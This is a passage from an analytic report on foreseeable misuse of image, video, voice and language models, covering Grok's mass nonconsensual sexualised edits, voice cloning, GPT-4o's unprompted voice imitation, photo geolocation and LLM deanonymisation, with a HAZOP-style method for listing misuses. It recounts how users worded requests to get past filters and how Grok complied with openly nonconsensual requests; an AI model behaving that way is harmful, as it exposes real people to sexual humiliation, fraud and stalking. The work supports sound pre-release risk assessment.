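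The estimate for children rests on fewer cases. The Center found 101 sexualised images of people who looked clearly under 18, after reviewing candidates by hand, and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of a different sample of about 20,000 images showed somebody who appeared to be 18 or younger, against the Center's 0.5%. But AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge ages, included 18-year-olds, and did not restrict its 2% to sexualised images.

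Even the lowest of these totals is very large by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still picture, but the forum built its collection over years, while Grok's users produced theirs in just over a week.

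### What the January restrictions changed

On 8 January, X limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. The following week, it announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to put real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such edits by location where they are illegal. The business news site Quartz took this as an admission that the capability still existed. In the terms used for Google's try-on tool, X had restricted one product without changing what the model could do.

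The restrictions changed what the public account produced. The Privacy Commissioner cites AI Forensics' finding that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from over half to about 10% by 13 and 14 January. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website.

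xAI gave the Privacy Commissioner a different account, according to which it had extended the same measures to the app, the website and the chatbot inside X on 14 January. A Reuters test makes that hard to accept, at least if "the same measures" means measures that worked. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another to the chatbot. They told it that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, 45 of 55 requests worked. On 27 and 28 January, 29 of 43 did. The success rate therefore fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts that could be chance.

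An ordinary photo file does not record whether the person pictured consented, but these reporters stated in the text of the request that the person had not, so the lack of a consent record does not explain why the model complied. In 31 of the 45 early successes, they also warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. Only seven of all the requests brought back a message calling them inappropriate.

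Later checks found that the problem had shrunk but not gone away. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that WIRED could still open dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. According to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), xAI then removed the links. These findings are better evidence of what Grok hosted than of what it could still generate, since people could have made some of the pictures before the curbs.

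The same month, the Privacy Commissioner concluded that X Corp. and xAI had not shown their safeguards to be effective. X Corp. had reported that "unwanted sexual content violations" fell by about half, but the baseline was unclear, and xAI supplied no figures for its own app and website. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, summarises a September report in The New York Times, in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material. Virginia and Oregon have also filed suits, which Barmann (2026) reported in November in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.

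### Foreseen, and rated low

xAI had considered this risk before it happened. The Privacy Commissioner obtained the company's privacy impact assessment, a document in which a company sets out how a product might affect people's privacy. It mentions that someone could use the system to generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Given the existing safeguards, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. One of the measures it relied on was a limit on how many requests people could send without logging in. Bad actors would then have to use an account, which xAI could ban.

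That plan is reasonable against a small number of determined offenders, but it does little against huge numbers of people with ordinary accounts, many of whom seem to have treated the misuse as a joke. The Commissioner found that xAI had never considered that large numbers of users might do this.

xAI also did not assess the @Grok account separately. It told the Commissioner that there was no need, because the account processed no new data and only gave users "an alternative means of access" to two existing services, generating a picture and posting it. That may well describe the software accurately, but a humiliating picture on one person's phone is different from the same picture underneath the victim's own post, where her friends and employer can see it. An assessment of the model alone will miss that difference. X Corp. had assessed only the older image model until March 2026, when it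 updated its document to cover Grok Imagine.

The companies said that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. Some certainly did, but that can't be the main explanation, because the Reuters reporters got their pictures by asking openly and adding that the victim would hate it.

Undressing strangers had gone from a candidate use to a confirmed one well before December. Reporters had described it on the same account in May, xAI had apparently responded to it, and outside groups had warned in August that worse was close. One could still argue that xAI made an honest mistake about scale, but this history makes that harder to believe.

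### Google's and OpenAI's chatbots

Other general chatbots could do this too. A week before the surge, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relayed a WIRED report that users had turned photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures with Google's and OpenAI's tools. Reddit users had been trading techniques in a thread that has since disappeared. Like Grok, both products offered general image editing from a photo and an instruction.

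Yet in January 2026, when Reuters sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same requests as Grok, all three declined to produce any images. The way the requests were made is enough to explain why the reporters got a different result from the Reddit users. The Reddit users compared notes to find wording that worked, while the reporters asked bluntly and volunteered that the subject had not consented, which made their requests about as easy to refuse as any could be. Google and OpenAI may also have tightened their safeguards in the intervening weeks.

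So the refusals are good evidence that the safeguards on those three products stopped casual users, but poor evidence about persistent ones. For harm on the scale of Grok's, casual users matter more because there are so many of them. A technique that people have to look up in a forum will spread more slowly than a request that anyone can think of and make under a photo already on the screen. Unlike Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini also weren't replying publicly with the results under the victims' own posts.

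### A voice from a portrait

ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 produced the one case in this group that might have surprised a careful evaluator, in February 2026. The Chinese technology site TechNode says the model generates pictures and sound together from text or uploaded images. ByteDance offered it for making short videos with several scenes and consistent characters. Pan Tianhong, founder of the video outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face but no recording of himself, and got back a video with a voice almost identical to his.

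Pan found this while ByteDance was still testing the model, and the company responded quickly. The operators of Jimeng, the app through which people in China used Seedance, cited user feedback and announced that they would no longer accept realistic photos or videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao, another ByteDance app, also began requiring people to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar.

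The case has no reported victims, and the only evidence is one demonstration, judged by the person whose voice it was. It still deserves attention because a voice is useful to fraudsters and a portrait is much easier to obtain than a recording. ByteDance's hurried response suggests the company had not expected this use, though it may have known the model could do it and underestimated how people would react.

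The model sampled a voice given a face, and it could have done this in two ways. It may have learned how faces relate to voices in general. A portrait shows a person's sex and approximate age, and perhaps some clues to build and background, all of which narrow down how the person is likely to sound. Or the model may have learned Pan's voice in particular. He runs a media company and appears in its videos, so his face and voice could easily have occurred together many times in the training data.

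Recall looks more likely. Thousands of distinct voices are compatible with a man's age, sex and build, so inference alone should produce a plausible stranger's voice and only rarely a near-copy of the right one. Pan was also the sort of person for whom recall would work. But his voice may have been typical for someone of his appearance, and people are not always good judges of recordings of themselves.

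To separate the explanations, a tester would need volunteers who have almost no recordings online, and a comparison group of well-known people who also consent. The tester uploads one portrait of each person, without a name or other text hinting at who the person is, and has the model produce the same neutral sentence several times. Listeners who don't know the answer then try to pick the person's real voice from a line-up of, say, five, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other four voices must belong to people of the same sex and similar age and accent, or listeners could succeed on those clues alone.

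If listeners do well with the famous people but no better than 20% with the unknown ones, the model is recalling voices. If they also score clearly above 20% with the unknown volunteers, faces must carry information about voices beyond age, sex and accent. Another check would be to have an unknown man who resembles Pan upload his own photo. Getting Pan's voice instead of one closer to his own would point to recall.

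If the model recalls voices from recordings, the people at risk are those with plenty of public recordings, such as politicians, presenters and anyone with a popular video channel. Much of that group is already exposed to voice cloning from the same recordings. Everybody with a photo online would be at risk if the model can infer a voice from a face. ByteDance's restriction covers both groups because it blocks all real faces as input, but it also stops honest users from appearing in their own videos.

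### Old operations, easier access

In most of these releases, the harmful operation was one that people already knew how to perform:

| Release | Operation | Already known? | What the release added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Replace clothing | Yes | Free software to run at home |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | Remove a watermark | Yes | A plain request, with no check on who owned the picture |
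| GPT‑4o images, 2025 | Produce a false receipt or passport | Yes | Legible text without any skill in design |
| Gemini and ChatGPT, 2025 | Replace clothing | Yes | A mainstream app, for users who swapped techniques |
| Grok, 2025–26 | Replace clothing | Yes, on the same account | Other people's photos, and results posted in public |
| Seedance 2.0, 2026 | Produce a voice from a portrait | Mainly in research | The operation itself, for ordinary users |

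Websites dedicated to undressing people in images followed the same course. Researchers who studied twenty of them as of August 2024 write in an article for the computing association USENIX that making a convincing deepfake used to require technical knowledge, access to the right forum, or money. The websites removed those obstacles, and Grok later let people make such images without visiting a dedicated website.

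An evaluator could have written the first five rows before the products came out by asking, for each advertised edit, who might be in the picture and whether they agreed to it. This requires no knowledge of diffusion models. The access column takes a little more thought, because the evaluator has to go through the list again whenever the company adds a button, a public account or a free tier.

The proportion may somewhat overstate how well the method works. These cases became known because journalists and users recognised them at once, and a bikini picture or a fake steakhouse bill is easy to recognise. Pan noticed the Seedance voice because it happened to be his own, and a stranger operation, such as extracting something private from a recording, could go on for months before anyone complained.

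## Audio and language releases and the uses found afterwards

A recording of somebody talking captures their words, voice, accent and mood, and some echo from the room. A speech model can copy all of these into a sentence the person never spoke. A language model can use a recording, a photo or a few hundred forum posts to work out facts the person never stated, which is less noticeable. Companies had named most of these uses before the public took them up, but naming them did not always help.

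### How three seconds of speech steer a model

Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, shows how a short clip conditions a speech model. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated speech much as a language model treats text. They used an existing compression program that cuts a recording into 75 slices a second and describes each with eight whole numbers, so three seconds become 225 slices, or 1,800 numbers. The first number in each slice carries coarse properties, including whose voice it is, and the other seven add detail.

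The user supplies a clip, its transcript and a new sentence. One network continues the clip's sequence to fit the new sentence, generating the first number for each slice of audio in turn. A second network fills in each slice's other seven numbers, also using the clip as a guide. The compression program then turns all the numbers back into sound. The weights don't change, so this is in-context learning with a voice as the example.

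The first network learned only to predict the next number in 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, read by about 7,000 people. A reader's voice rarely changes mid-sentence, so the most likely continuation of a clip is more speech in the same voice.

To measure the likeness, Wang and colleagues used a program that checks whether two recordings come from the same person and gives a score between −1 and 1. Pairs of real recordings of one person averaged 0.754. VALL-E scored 0.580, and the best earlier system scored 0.337. When the researchers withheld the clip from the first network, VALL-E's score fell to 0.236, even though the second network still had it. Human listeners rated VALL-E's likeness at 4.38 out of 5 and that of real recordings at 4.5, though they heard only 40 speakers.

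VALL-E also copied the echo of the room and the speaker's emotion, such as anger. This is as useful for faking a phone call from a frightened person in a stairwell as it is for dubbing. Wang and colleagues themselves named two misuses, fooling voice identification and impersonating a specific person. A year and a half later, *VALL-E 2* (2024) presented the successor as the first system of its kind to reach human parity.

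### Cloning, editing and cleaning up

Meta's Voicebox took the idea further. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Voicebox*, trained a model on audiobooks by hiding a stretch of each recording and having the model fill it in from the surrounding sound and the full transcript. This is the two-pixel example again, with time in place of left and right. What Voicebox does depends on which part the user leaves blank:

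| Operation | What the user supplies | What Voicebox generates |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice | A clip of the person and a new sentence | The sentence in that person's voice |
| Editing spoken words | A recording and a changed transcript | The changed words only |
| Removing a noise | A recording and its true transcript | The words under the noise |
| Changing the style | One recording, and a clip in another style | The same words, with the same timing, in the other style |

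Copying a speaker's style should also copy the accent, at least in part. But users could not copy one attribute of a style separately. For example, Le and colleagues note that a user could not take the voice from one clip and the emotion from another. Someone who wanted to change only a speaker's accent would have needed a different tool.

Le and colleagues tested noise removal by covering half of each recording with loud noise. A speech-recognition program then got 41.2% of the words wrong. A specialised noise remover reduced this to 32.5%, and Voicebox reduced it to 2.0%, slightly better than the 2.2% for the original clean recordings. The comparison was uneven because Voicebox had the transcript and the position of the noise, and the specialised program had neither. Voicebox generated speech from the transcript in the right voice instead of recovering the buried words from the sound.

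If someone uses a speech-editing model to restore a witness's sentence that is partly obscured by noise, the result will contain whatever words the user typed. Removing a noise and forging a quotation are nearly the same operation, because in both the user marks a stretch of speech and supplies the words to put there. The model cannot verify that the speaker said them. It is hard to see how a developer could train such a model not to forge quotations without also losing its ability to repair recordings.

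Le and colleagues at Meta offered a detector as a safeguard and called it highly effective. It distinguished original recordings from Voicebox's output perfectly, but probably by detecting traces that the last stage of the software leaves on any sound. When they passed real speech through that stage too, accuracy dropped to 91% for recordings in which Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech, and to 70% for those in which it had generated 30%. Guessing would give 50%. They attribute the drop to the crude way the detector averages over a whole clip, which a better design might fix. Still, changing one word in a minute of real speech can reverse its meaning, and would presumably be harder to detect.

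### Three decisions about release

ElevenLabs, Meta and OpenAI each had a voice-cloning model to release between January 2023 and March 2024, and they made very different decisions.

The start-up ElevenLabs opened a public test version of its voice-cloning tool on 23 January 2023, Gizmodo reported. Any registered user could clone a voice by uploading a sample longer than one minute, according to ForkLog. Six days later, users of the forum 4chan were posting clips in which the apparent voices of Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and others made racist remarks. Vice found that the posters appeared to have used ElevenLabs' product. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that many of the posts mentioned the company by name, and that some users complained that it had banned them.

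ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse on the Monday. By the Wednesday it had announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, that it would launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Soon afterwards a reporter used ElevenLabs to clone his own voice and get into his bank account, which was the first of the two misuses Microsoft's researchers had named. Cloning was the advertised feature, and making a celebrity's voice say slurs is such an obvious use of it that the company hardly needed a longer list of misuses to foresee it.

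Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and published the paper and some samples, but did not release the model or code because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft did not make VALL-E available either, so the Voicebox paper could not include it in its listening tests. In March 2024, OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second voice sample, to a small group of partners. They had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

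Neither Voicebox nor Voice Engine led to anything like the 4chan episode, as one would expect with so few users. It is harder to say how much harm was prevented by restricting access, because by then anyone could use ElevenLabs instead. ElevenLabs could change its rules within days because it had kept its model on its own servers, unlike Stability AI with Stable Diffusion.

### Checking whose voice it is

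Voice-cloning companies need to find out whether the speaker agreed, but a recording, like a photo, doesn't show consent. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. IT Brew (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Two years after the 4chan clips, ElevenLabs still relied on the user's own declaration. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, a stronger check, but Consumer Reports judged that people could easily get round it. Resemble AI's check was also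 stronger than a tick box, but imperfect. NBC Miami counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards, presumably the first four plus Descript.

A tick box may help a company in court, but it is no more of a safeguard than Google's request that shoppers upload only photos of themselves. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Consumer Reports recommended watermarks in generated audio and spoken consent statements unique to each request. A unique statement helps because no old interview or voicemail will contain it.

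The harm now also extends beyond celebrities. Axios reports that Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from a tearful person posing as his son. The caller said he was in jail after a car accident that had hurt a pregnant woman. Schildhorn was about to wire money when his real son called. In 2024, voters received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in a primary. The consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million.

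Music generators that accept an uploaded recording make authorisation harder still. A song can have a singer, a composer and a record company, and each may hold different rights. A user might have the singer's permission to clone her voice but no permission to rework the melody. A spoken consent statement covers only the voice. An evaluator therefore needs at least two entries on the list for each uploaded song, one for misuse of the voice and one for misuse of the protected work.

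### A voice nobody asked for

The products discussed so far clone a voice when a user tells them to. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare instances during testing, GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, answered in a voice like the user's without being prompted to. In an example that The Decoder highlighted, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice resembling the tester's.

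VALL-E suggests why GPT‑4o could imitate a user's voice by accident. Like VALL-E, GPT‑4o continues a sequence, and in a spoken conversation that sequence already contains the user's speech. Several minutes of talk can serve as a reference clip far longer than the three seconds VALL-E needed. OpenAI had worried about people uploading a clip and asking for speech in that voice, which it compared with the risks of Voice Engine, but accidental imitation can happen without an uploaded clip or any bad intention.

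OpenAI used two safeguards. It trained the model on answers spoken in one of a few preset voices recorded with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the model's speech in real time and stops the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. OpenAI reports that the classifier's *recall*, the share of wrong voices it catches, was 1.0, and that its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

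The classifier's perfect recall was measured on what OpenAI calls "meaningful deviations" in an internal test set. Its precision depends on how common wrong voices are. If half the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal conversations. If only one conversation in a thousand went wrong in ordinary use, the same classifier would cut off about forty normal ones for every bad one. OpenAI concedes that it disconnects some conversations unnecessarily, especially when they are not in English.

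The underlying model kept the ability, and OpenAI says that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness". The classifier keeps the risk small in this product, but anyone who put the same model into another product would also need to include the classifier.

### Recordings and photos as questions

GPT‑4o can also take a recording and answer in words, for example by identifying the speaker or guessing where they grew up. A pasted email, a spreadsheet or a photo is a conditioning input for a language model in the same sense as a prompt, since each changes which answer is most probable. The user gets back a statement about the input rather than an edited version of it.

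Harm is much harder to detect when it depends on who receives the output. A filter can detect nudity in a generated picture, but it can do little with the sentence "This is probably the café on the corner of such-and-such street", because a tourist sorting holiday photos and a stalker looking for an ex-wife would get the same sentence. OpenAI's moderation of GPT‑4o's voice conversations checks a transcript for categories of dangerous content, so a street name would presumably pass.

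OpenAI therefore trained GPT‑4o to refuse some questions. The model should decline to identify a person by voice, but may name the author of a famous line that someone reads aloud, such as Abraham Lincoln. An early version declined in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version in 98%. When asked about a speaker's traits, the model should refuse to guess those a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, and hedge about those it can, such as accent. Correct responses to these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

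OpenAI had faced the same problem with pictures a year earlier. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists identifying people in photos among the privacy risks tested before release. The tests used photos of celebrities, members of Congress and employees, who stood in for private people. OpenAI found that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of the time and reduce its accuracy to zero. These figures measure the safeguard, not how many faces the model would recognise without it. The Decoder reported that the model could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few pictures online. If Seedance 2.0 produced a voice from a portrait by recalling the person, it follows the same pattern.

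Refusing to describe people's faces deprives blind users of useful information, a drawback that refusing to undress strangers doesn't have. OpenAI had tried the model with Be My Eyes, a service that describes the world to blind people, and the testers repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see at a glance. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone.

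### Finding where a photo was taken

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models it advertised as able to crop and transform images and search the web while reasoning (OpenAI, 2025). Users on X quickly discovered that o3 was good at working out where a photo had been taken, sometimes down to the restaurant, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Models Are Surprisingly Good At Geoguessing*. TechSpot described people giving it menus and selfies and telling it to pretend it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations from street scenes. Most of this use was playful, but it immediately raised concerns about doxxing (publishing somebody's private details, such as an address).

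*o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) reports on a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a player ranked just below the game's top division. Patterson guessed better in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points because it was much closer in the rounds it won. Patterson also put false coordinates into some of the image files. The coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture showed an Andean landscape, and o3 detected the mismatch and ignored them. Five rounds are too few to rank o3 against human experts, but they show that stripping the location data from a photo is no longer enough to hide where it was taken.

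OpenAI had already tested this use in 2023, and the GPT‑4V system card warned that it could expose people who don't want to be found. OpenAI was reassured that the model could mostly name only the city, which made it less likely that anyone would find a precise location "via the model alone". That was reasonable for a model on its own, but o3 could also zoom in on a shop sign and look it up, so the earlier finding didn't apply to it.

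How much o3 itself added is less clear. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* reports TechCrunch's finding that o3 was not much better at this than the older GPT‑4o, and that it sometimes got the place wrong or gave up. If so, ChatGPT had been able to do this for months, and the main change in April 2025 was that a game made the use popular. Grok's public replies likewise popularized the use of AI to undress people in photos.

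### What ordinary writing gives away

With text, the user doesn't need an upload field. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) pasted people's comments into language models and asked what sort of person had written them. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection. GPT‑4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, because drivers make hook turns there.

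For the main test, the researchers took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight traits, including age, income, location and place of birth. They then had nine models guess the same traits. GPT‑4 did best, with a first guess that agreed with the human label 85.5% of the time and one of its first three guesses agreeing 95.2% of the time. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51%. Unlike the models, the human labellers could use a search engine and see which Reddit communities the comments came from. But Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast.

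The headline figure needs some caution because the labels are what careful readers concluded about each person, without checking with that person. A model that repeats a reader's mistake is therefore marked correct. The traits also differ in difficulty. GPT‑4 reached 97.8% on sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time, and 62.5% on income. The 86% for location is the most striking result, because the model had to name the place itself instead of choosing from a list.

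GPT‑4 still got the location right about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had blanked out every place name it detected, using slang and other hints. The models also rarely refused the task, with refusal rates ranging from zero for Meta's models to 10.7% for Google's. Many of Google's refusals were on comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter.

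The makers' safety work had concentrated on dangerous or offensive outputs, which did not cover an output like "Melbourne". However, OpenAI had mentioned the broader risk in its March 2023 safety report on GPT‑4, that people might use the model together with outside data to identify individuals. Staab and colleagues sent their data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing.

### From a trait to a name

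Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify anonymous posters by name, rather than only infer traits such as being a middle-aged woman in Melbourne. They needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each person to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

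A second experiment worked in the opposite direction, starting with 987 known people on LinkedIn and searching for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarised what each person had revealed, a search picked out similar profiles, and further models compared the most likely ones. The system found 45.1% of the accounts when set cautiously enough that 99% of its matches were right. The baseline, a method researchers had once used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1% when adapted to jobs, cities and programming languages.

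People who linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile were not trying hard to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say their reported success rates are probably too high for the average anonymous account. People who write little are also harder to identify. Among Reddit users who discussed films in separate communities, the system linked 3.1% of those who mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct.

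The researchers did run one test on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and 33 of the scientists talked about their past research. The agent named nine of the 33 correctly, as far as the researchers could judge by hand, and two wrongly. For the other 22, it gave no name or refused.

One of the paper's more alarming results rests on thin evidence. In the experiments with known matches, every person searched for was in the pool, but a real attacker often won't know whether a match exists. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match, their system would find about 9% of the matches with 90% precision. To do that, it would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so the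 estimate depends on having seen no errors among them, and the true error rate could easily be hundreds of times higher. They acknowledge that the measure is unstable when matches are this rare.

None of this undermines the main comparison, in which the older method found almost nobody. The web searches also took little ingenuity. Lermen and colleagues say the capability "comes for free", because they only gave an existing agent a summary of a profile and asked it to identify the person.

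The researchers doubt that model makers can block this use. A refusal can catch somebody who asks outright for the name behind an account, but the larger system works by summarising posts, searching for similar profiles and ranking the results, all of which recruiters do routinely. The researchers suggest that forums could limit how quickly anyone can download their users' posts. This would slow down a search through thousands of accounts, but it would do little to protect someone from a single stalker, who can copy the posts by hand.

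## Building the list of candidate uses

An evaluator could have listed many of the misuses of past models before those models were released by going through a grid of inputs, operations, subjects and authorisations. The worked example is the hypothetical video generator.

### Recording the input channels

A product usually has more input channels than upload buttons. This is an invented inventory for the video generator, supposing that the company is also thinking of letting people download the weights:

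| Input channel | What it supplies | App | Developer interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description or instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main upload | The picture, clip or recording to work on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mask | The region to change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference with a role | A face, voice, style or movement to copy | One per request | Several | No limit |
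| Chat history | Earlier messages, uploads and results | Yes | If the business sends it | If the user's software keeps it |
| Other users' posts | Public pictures and clips | Yes | No | Only by saving the file first |
| Fine-tuning files | Examples that adjust the weights | No | Approved businesses | Yes |

The lower rows are the easiest to overlook. A mask is part of the request, because the outline of somebody's clothes marks what the model should replace, but a text-only filter doesn't check it. Chat history matters because GPT‑4o sometimes imitated users' voices using only the conversation so far. Grok was so damaging because it took other people's posts as input. With fine-tuning files, a user can train a copy of the model a little further, for instance on pictures of one person.

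A reference role is the setting that determines what the model takes from an upload. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) classifies speech tools by which input supplies the content and which supplies the manner of speaking. A tool that takes the content from text and the manner from a recording clones a voice. If the content and the manner come from two different recordings, the tool makes one speaker sound like another. An inventory with a single row for "recording", regardless of role, would merge these two uses.

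The access columns can matter as much as the rows. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 5,940 pairs of pictures and instructions to Alibaba's image editor through its developer interface, and sent the same pairs to the downloadable model that the editor is based on. The interface blocked 6.8% of the requests, while the downloaded model blocked none. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, reports that the tools it could identify behind fake nude images were built on open models such as Stable Diffusion. Video seems to be following the same pattern. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a handful of downloadable models, whose variants spread mostly through a few websites.

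### Defining the operations with guide words

Asking a team "what else could someone do with this?" tends to produce misuses that were recently in the news. Chemical engineers faced a similar problem with accidents, and in the 1970s they developed hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP. The standard guide is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team divides a plant into parts and writes down what each part is supposed to do, called its design intent. The team then applies a short list of guide words to each property of each part. For a pipe, "more" applied to pressure gives too much pressure, and "reverse" applied to flow gives liquid running backwards. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

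For a generative model, the advertised use can stand in for the design intent. One difference is that a deviation in a chemical plant is usually a malfunction, whereas a generator that undresses a stranger is working perfectly well and it is the user who has departed from the intent. The guide words still work as prompts for the imagination. The meanings in this table follow Primatech, a process-safety firm, and the operations are an adaptation to media:

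| Guide word | Meaning in HAZOP | Operation on media | Example of a misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, less | None or less of what was intended | Remove | Taking out a watermark |
| More | A greater quantity | Extend | Continuing real footage with events that never happened |
| As well as | The intention plus something else | Add | Putting a weapon in somebody's hand |
| Part of | Only some of the intention | Extract | Lifting a singer's voice out of a song |
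| Reverse | The logical opposite | Restore | Undoing the blur on a witness's face |
| Other than | Something quite different | Replace, transfer or convert | New clothes, a borrowed voice, or a voice made from a portrait |

That gives eight operations. "Other than" covers three of them because the user can substitute new content, content from another input, or another medium.

Primatech warns that a team choosing deviations by rote from a standard set is likely to miss important ones. It helps to combine each guide word with an attribute, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) does for machine-learning systems. Applying "other than" to clothes gives the outfit change, applying it to a speaker's words gives a forged quotation, and applying it to the background puts a politician in a building he never visited.

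The choice of eight words is partly a matter of taste. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, so the result depends on who does it. Another team might merge "replace" with "transfer" or split "restore" in two. Such differences do little harm as long as every use fits under at least one word.

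### Listing subjects and authorisations

For the video generator, six subjects are enough to start with: a private adult, a public figure, a child, a document that people accept as proof, a protected work, and a place or event. Text can also contain a subject, such as a named person.

Developers already divide subjects in much this way when they write safeguards. When it launched GPT‑4o's image generator, OpenAI blocked edits to uploaded photos of children, allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, and refused requests for the style of a living artist. Applying these boundaries is harder than writing them. OpenAI's classifier, which was tuned to treat doubtful cases as children, recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children in a test set, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else.

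Some misuses need a picture of two people. In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug. Neither input looks harmful, but the video would show a meeting that never took place. When they collected starting pictures for violence and discrimination, photos of one person were often useless, so they cut people out of separate photos and placed them on a shared background. The final benchmark has 392 picture-prompt pairs in ten categories of harm. Filters that checked only the text or only the picture failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. An evaluator should therefore check whether adding a second person to the picture would make each listed use more harmful.

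Authorisation can take three values: full, none, and disputed. "Disputed" covers permission that exists but may not extend to the use in question. Hutiri and colleagues describe voice actors whose contracts, some signed as early as 2005, allowed unlimited use of their recordings. It is hard to believe that anyone signing in 2005 meant to agree to voice cloning. Authorisation can also be disputed when the person is dead. In February 2024, two activist groups generated the voices of school shooting victims to press the US Congress for gun control. Whether a parent can give permission on a victim's behalf is a moral question, and an evaluator can only record that people disagree about it.

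### Attaching harms

Next, the evaluator writes down who would be hurt and how. Published taxonomies help because they list harms the team may not have thought of.

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people were using what the systems could already do, with little technical skill, and not attacking the systems themselves. The researchers sorted these uses into ten tactics and counted the medium involved. Some of the counts are directly useful for filling in a grid:

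| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Falsifying evidence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
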